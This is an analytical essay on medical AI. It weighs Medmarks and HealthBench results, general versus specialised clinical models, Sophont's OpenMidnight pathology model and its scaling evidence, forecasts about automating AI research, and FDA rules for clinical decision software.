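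High reasoning effort improved scores on all but two benchmarks. One of those two tested whether models recognise that "none of the above" is the correct answer, similar to the test Bedi's team tried. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix that weakness, at least in these two models.

Models also wrote more on questions they got wrong, probably because harder questions lead to both longer responses and more errors. Warner and colleagues reject this pattern as evidence that long reasoning causes errors, since raising the reasoning effort improved scores overall.

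So the forecast holds up, but the effect is modest. Even with its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth on the verifiable tasks with 0.626, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. A strong general model evidently doesn't need a separate reasoning stage for many of these questions. However, many of the prompts given to every model included an instruction to think step by step, so even the models without reasoning training probably did some reasoning. Medmarks therefore mostly measures how much reasoning training adds beyond that instruction.

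The closed models also used far fewer tokens. GLM 4.7, the best open-weight model, scored 0.620, close to GPT-5.2's 0.624, but it wrote about 2,700 tokens per answer, while GPT-5.2 wrote fewer than 500. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 cost around ten times as much per question as the other closed models.

Small gaps in the ranking are not very reliable. Grok 4's score on M-ARC varied by 0.11, or eleven questions out of a hundred, when the team shuffled the answer options, but by only 0.02 when they repeated the test with the options in the same order.

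### Evidence from doctors and patients

Medmarks consists mainly of single, text-only questions. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that it covers safety and bias only thinly and that a benchmark score isn't clinical competence. In practice, a patient may leave out the important symptom, or a busy doctor may ignore a correct answer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test built from hospital data, on which models did markedly worse than their exam results would suggest.

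HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, comes closer to how people use these models. It has 5,000 conversations with patients or health workers, and more than 250 physicians helped write about 49,000 criteria for judging the replies. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a podcast interview with OpenAI's head of health AI, GPT-4o scored 0% on the hardest subset when the test was new, and by early 2026 OpenAI's models had reached 40%. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the rise fits Abraham's forecast. It's weak support, though, because OpenAI changed much else in that time and trains its models with help from the same group of physicians.

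Google compared its medical system, AMIE, with board-certified clinicians on more than 300 difficult published cases. NEJM Journal Watch reports that AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities more often than unassisted physicians did, although AMIE had only the history of the illness and the physicians also had test results. The result is impressive, but the task was narrow because someone had already examined the patient, decided what was relevant and written it down.

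Trials in clinics are rarer. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, carried out a randomised trial of an AI assistant for doctors. The Cognitive Revolution's host says that patients whose doctors used it had better outcomes, and that the difference was statistically significant. That makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't measure the size of the benefit. The trial also compared having an assistant with having none, so it can't show whether the model's reasoning made the difference.

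### Does medicine need its own language models?

A study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, published in June 2026, made it much harder to dismiss the obvious objection to a company like Sophont, that general models are already better. It compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians. According to OncoDaily's *Vivek Subbiah*, the study tested medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians, and responses to real clinical queries, for which physicians made 1,800 judgments without knowing which system had produced the answer. The general models did better on all three. On the real queries, the specialised tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*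 (2026). Axios (2026) concluded that OpenEvidence and similar companies may lack the protection from OpenAI that they were counting on.

In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer wrote that the first draft of the study had "fundamental flaws", but said its basic observation might be right. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, argued that the more important gap is the scarcity of independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes, even though doctors regularly use both.

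Medmarks instead compares medical models with the general models they started from, and the medical models usually scored higher. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, against 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 0.378, against 0.321 for its general counterpart, and AntAngelMed scored 0.552, against 0.517 for Ling Flash 2.0. But the medical models also used four to nine times as much chip time, which suggests that they wrote much longer answers. Some of the apparent benefit of medical training may therefore come from reasoning. That would fit the forecast in Abraham's essay better than it would fit the case for specialised models.

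The gains also look small compared with progress in general models. Qwen3 8B, a general reasoning model less than a third the size of MedGemma 27B, had the same score, 0.502.

Both versions of Medmarks propose that adapting the best general models to medicine should improve them further. The closest test is Baichuan M3, a medical version of the large Qwen3 235B, and its results partly support the hypothesis. It did slightly worse than the original on verifiable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly better on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516), and it cost about 40% less to run. It also seems to have lost the ability to use tools. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 still beat Baichuan M3 on both parts, so on text the Medmarks figures favour general models for anyone free to choose, but medical training for a hospital that must run a smaller open-weight model on its own computers.

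Adapting a strong model isn't simple either. In a later Bluesky post, Abraham asked whether anyone had achieved "meaningful performance gains" by applying reinforcement learning to gpt-oss, and said there were no good examples.

His own case for Sophont has less to do with text. When he announced the company, he compared existing medical models to the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant, because each model handles only one kind of data about a patient. The comparison explains what he thinks narrow medical models lack, but it doesn't answer the objection that general models are good enough. The Information Bottleneck's *EP27* (2026), an interview with him, describes the plan to train models on tissue images, brain scans and clinical text and eventually combine them. Medmarks covers only text, so it can't show whether that would work. One of its results is a small warning, though,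 because a version of Qwen3 30B-A3B that also handles images scored 0.551 on the verifiable tasks, slightly below the text-only model's 0.559.

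## Data, scale and how soon research will be automated

Abraham introduced Sophont in 2025 with a blog post titled "Medical AI Manifesto", according to the company's page of papers and press, *Multimodal foundation models for healthcare*. In the posts that launched the company, he called the medical models then in use "inflexible, rigid, suited for narrow tasks focused on individual data modalities". A modality is one kind of data, such as X-rays or doctors' notes. He used the parable of the blind men and the elephant to make the same criticism. A model that handles one modality can be right about a tissue slide and still miss something obvious from the patient's history.

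He wanted a single, open model that takes in every kind of data: "We need a DeepSeek for medical AI." The parable supports the case for a single model but not for openness, because a closed company could build one too. A large hospital network may be better placed to do it. CAP Today's *pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2026) describes Apollo, which its developers trained on about 25 billion records from 7.2 million patients of one American health system. The records cover 28 modalities and more than three decades, so Apollo can learn how one patient's slides, laboratory tests and notes relate to one another. Public datasets seldom include such varied data from the same patient. Sophont's public tissue slides and brain scans, for example, come from different people.

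A lot depends on whether a small company can manage without private data. Abraham discussed this in an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck published on 2 March 2026. The hosts' takeaways include the claims that small public datasets can rival huge private ones, that AI research may become automated before biology or chemistry, and that the feared wait of five to ten years applies mainly to drug discovery. The hosts wrote these takeaways, so the wording is a better guide to Abraham's opinions than to how firmly he holds them.

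### What OpenMidnight shows about scale

The evidence for the first claim is OpenMidnight, a model that turns pictures of tissue into lists of numbers that other software can use to detect cancer or grade a tumour. Sophont's *How to Train a State-of-the-Art Pathology Foundation Model with $1.6k*, a report that Abraham co-wrote, describes how it was trained. The team started with Meta's DINOv2, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary images, and trained it further on about 12,000 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that covers 32 types of cancer.

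A digitised slide is too large for a model to process at once, so the team cut small patches from random places and discarded the uninformative ones. DINOv2 trains the model without labels, by teaching it to produce the same representation for differently cropped and recoloured versions of a patch. This encourages it to ignore superficial differences. Another part of the training objective keeps the representations of different patches spread out, since otherwise the model could meet the first goal by producing the same representation for every patch.

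Training used eight H100 chips for about 83 hours, or 667 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, it cost roughly $1,670. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, this figure covers only the final run, and it also excludes what Meta spent on DINOv2. The recipe came largely from Midnight, a model that the company Kaiko.AI described in April 2025. Sophont estimates that Midnight took sixteen times as many chip-hours.

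OpenMidnight averaged 0.775 over thirteen tests. The best version of Midnight, trained on 92,000 slides, averaged 0.774. UNI-2 scored 0.773 with 350,000 slides, and Virchow2 scored 0.766 with 3.1 million. The gaps are tiny, and OpenMidnight's first place depends on one test, Cam16, where it scored 0.946 and UNI-2 scored 0.868. Without Cam16, OpenMidnight's average falls to 0.761, behind Midnight at 0.770 and UNI-2 at 0.765. (The report's text has the Cam16 score swapped with the one for another test, BreakHis, but either way the lead comes from a single unusually high score.) The podcast's hosts described the result as "on par", which is fair.

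It is still surprising that so few slides were enough to reach parity. The cleanest comparison in Sophont's table is between two versions of Kaiko's own Midnight model. The one trained on 12,000 slides scored 0.760, and the one trained on 92,000 scored 0.761. DINOv2, with no pathology training, scored 0.668. The first 12,000 slides evidently improved performance on these tests a great deal, and the next 80,000 added very little.

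That looks more like redundancy in the data than a refutation of scaling. Sophont's team drew 29 million distinct patches from its 12,000 slides, which is not a small dataset, and patches from more slides of the same cancers would probably look much like those already in it. The model was also large. The result concerns only quantity, and it doesn't fully support the hosts' slogan that "data quality beats data quantity" because nobody compared good slides with bad ones while keeping the number the same.

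The Sophont team doubted the tests too, noting that on one of them, a model never trained on pathology slides could beat every pathology model. Their concern proved justified when MedARC, the research community Abraham founded, put together a broader set of tests for its 2026 project *nanopath*. The new tests cover learning from only sixteen examples, predicting mutations and survival, and robustness, which is roughly whether a model's description of tissue stays the same when a different hospital prepares the slide.

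| Model | Slides used in training | Average in Sophont's report | nanopath score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.751 | 0.619 |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 0.773 | 0.615 |
| DINOv2-giant, no pathology training | 0 | 0.668 | 0.563 |
| Midnight, small version | 12,000 | 0.760 | 0.555 |
| OpenMidnight | 12,000 | 0.775 | 0.549 |

On these tests OpenMidnight did worse than the Meta model it had started from. It scored about the same as UNI-2 on the simplest kind of test, which fits a basic classifier to the model's numerical output (0.793 against 0.791). But with sixteen examples it scored 0.434 against 0.696, and on robustness 0.744 against 0.864. The two models trained on hundreds of thousands of slides were clearly ahead overall. They differ from OpenMidnight in other ways, so the extra slides may not be the whole reason, but the claim that 12,000 slides are enough looks much weaker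 than it did in November 2025.

OpenMidnight did better in an outside test. *OpenPath*, which introduces another pathology model, tested models by using them to predict gene activity from the appearance of liver cancer tissue. The samples came from a hospital in Seoul, and no public model had trained on them. OpenMidnight's predictions had an average correlation of 0.300 with the real measurements, almost the same as UNI-2's 0.301 and slightly better than Virchow2's 0.292. OpenPath came first with 0.323. It was also trained only on public slides, but from many more collections than TCGA. The results support using public data, but give less support to the idea that a small amount of it is enough.

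Abraham's own group has also found that scale matters in brain imaging. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2,100 hours of brain scans and observed "strict power law scaling, albeit with limits". Under a power law, each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.1, for instance, the error falls by about 21% each time. Abraham co-wrote the paper, so he presumably accepts that quantity sometimes matters. However, all the brain-scan models they tested struggled to beat a simple baseline that uses only how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

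Private data probably matter most where they link different kinds of information. *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* describes PRISM2, a model trained on 2.3 million slides and 14 million questions and answers drawn from 700,000 pathology reports. PRISM2 matched or beat commercial products at detecting prostate and breast cancer. From a report, a model can learn what a pathologist concluded from a slide, which it can't learn by comparing crops of the same patch. Sophont will need this kind of linked data for its plan to combine modalities, and OpenMidnight is little evidence that a small public collection can supply it.

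### AI research before biology?

The hosts' second takeaway is that AI research "might get automated sooner than biology or chemistry". They give no argument for it. The usual argument is that an AI system improves at research by proposing an idea, testing it and learning from the result, so it improves fastest where tests are quick and cheap. Reis-Filho and Chang, in an essay on medical superintelligence, use this to explain why AI excelled at software and mathematics before biomedicine. In those two fields, computers can read the problems directly and check candidate solutions quickly. Abraham may well reason the same way, but the published summary attributes only the conclusion to him.

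His own community's nanopath project is a good example of research with fast experiments. An earlier version of the project's page lists Abraham as a contributor. MedARC describes nanopath as compatible with "autoresearch", in which an AI agent edits the training code, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Each model trains in under 45 minutes on a single chip and takes less than 15 more to test, so one chip can complete about 24 rounds a day, or over 8,000 a year. By contrast, the podcast's hosts, Shwartz-Ziv and Roush, summarise the battery developer Qichao Hu as saying that a single trial in a traditional laboratory can take a year, with perhaps a 40% chance of success.

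Hu wants to test a thousand candidates in parallel in automated laboratories and cut that year to a week. This would help enormously but still allow only 52 rounds a year. A thousand parallel tests are also less useful than a thousand consecutive ones, because the results of one can't guide the choice of the next. Many biological experiments are also limited by how fast cells and tumours grow, which robots don't change.

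*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose AI research experiments well. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resistant to attacks. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts also worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task serves as the standard.

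Each model is rated by its compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the compute the model needs. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

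However, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The recent models have mainly become much quicker at reaching a good result. PathAI, which makes pathology software, saw something similar on a small scale. In its *autonomous agents for ml research acceleration*, an agent searched for better ways to train a model that spots flaws in slides. It found settings that reached the usual performance in about 15,000 steps instead of 25,000, but none that clearly beat the usual recipe over a full training run. PathAI notes that it had limited the agent to short experiments, which favour settings that make a model learn quickly.

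TasteVal also leaves out a large part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and they gave the model the problem. In *rTaste* (2026), by contrast, agents start from a published paper and must decide what is worth testing. *rTaste* also notes in its literature review that coding agents tend to be overconfident about whether they have succeeded, even on tasks with clear criteria.

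Judgment about untried ideas is harder to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that another test, Baig and colleagues' *TASTE* (2026), isolates this judgment but scores models on whether they agree with experts, rather than on what the ideas would have led to. The experts could be wrong, so a high score wouldn't prove that a model can pick good research projects.

TasteVal fits the argument about feedback, because the best model beat the experts on problems where an experiment could correct it within hours. TasteVal can't show how models do when feedback is slow or missing. "AI research" may therefore be too broad for Abraham's forecast. The experimental loop is well on the way to being automated, but choosing what to work on may take longer, in AI as well as in biology.

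He is probably right about the order. His forecast is also cautious, since "might" and "sooner" don't commit him to a date or to a particular gap between the fields.

### The five-to-ten-year wait

The third claim is that some medical AI can reach patients sooner than people fear. According to The Information Bottleneck, some text-based software that advises clinicians can be sold without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the long wait is "really about drug discovery".

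The first part is correct, with conditions. A Stanford lecture on medical AI lists such software under "What is Not Regulated?", citing FDA answers from 2024. Congress created the exemption in a 2016 law. To qualify, the software must work with medical information such as notes and guidelines, and must not analyse images or signals. It must also advise a health professional who can check the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

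A model that reads a patient's notes and suggests diagnoses to a doctor, with reasons, can therefore qualify for the exemption. It loses the exemption if it advises patients directly or analyzes a tissue slide. This is awkward for Sophont, whose planned model combines text with tissue images and brain scans. The exemption is more useful to its competitors in text, such as OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians. NEJM AI Grand Rounds, a medical journal's podcast, discussed both in 2026 as products already available.

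Regulated software doesn't necessarily take five years either. The Stanford lecture gives the example of Bunkerhill BMD, which estimates bone density from CT scans. Its developers validated it on 371 existing scans from four sites, where it detected 81% of positive cases and correctly cleared 78% of negative ones. Using existing scans avoids the slowest part of medical research, waiting to see what happens to patients, but it provides weaker evidence because it can't show whether the software helped them.

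Drug development is different. The summary of Sequoia Capital's interview with the biologist Patrick Hsu, *Arc Institute’s Patrick Hsu on Building an App Store for Biology*, says outright that discovery is not the bottleneck and that trials and testing slow development down. Even discovery still needs a lot of laboratory work. In *AI After Drug Development*, a conversation published by Asterisk, one speaker says that BindCraft, a program for designing proteins, works very well but that its users still need extensive testing and good judgment.

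So Abraham draws the line in roughly the right place, but one of his nearer-term hopes falls on the wrong side of it. The hosts report that he sees partnerships with drug companies as a source of "near-term impact". Such deals could bring Sophont revenue quickly, but any new drug they produced would still have to go through trials.

According to the hosts, Abraham is most excited about using medical AI to find things doctors can't see, such as a gene mutation from the appearance of a tissue slide. Progress here may be limited by the science rather than by regulators. In nanopath's mutation tests, a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking of slides with and without a mutation. The best of the listed models scored 0.66, and OpenMidnight scored 0.61. These are quick tests on modest amounts of data, and models built for a particular mutation may do much better, but general pathology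 models seem far from detecting mutations reliably.

Neither Abraham's Bluesky posts nor the published notes to the interview contain a dated forecast of general AI progress, although he may have made one on X, where he posts most. His undated "AI winter" post is too ambiguous to count. Sophont's plans are easier to check. In September 2025, Pulse 2.0's *Sophont* reported that the company planned to offer medical technology and drug companies access to its models through an online service later that year. Sophont released OpenMidnight's weights in November, but in June 2026 a company page still described its first commercial product as "in active development". The same page gives the company's aim as "open medical superintelligence", without a date.

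All three claims suit his business. Sophont had raised $9.22 million by late 2025, too little to assemble millions of private slides, so it needs small public datasets to be good enough, research to get cheaper and regulators to be flexible. That is a reason to check the claims, and to his credit he has made some of this easy. Sophont published OpenMidnight's weights and training code, and the model's weakest results come from the community he founded.
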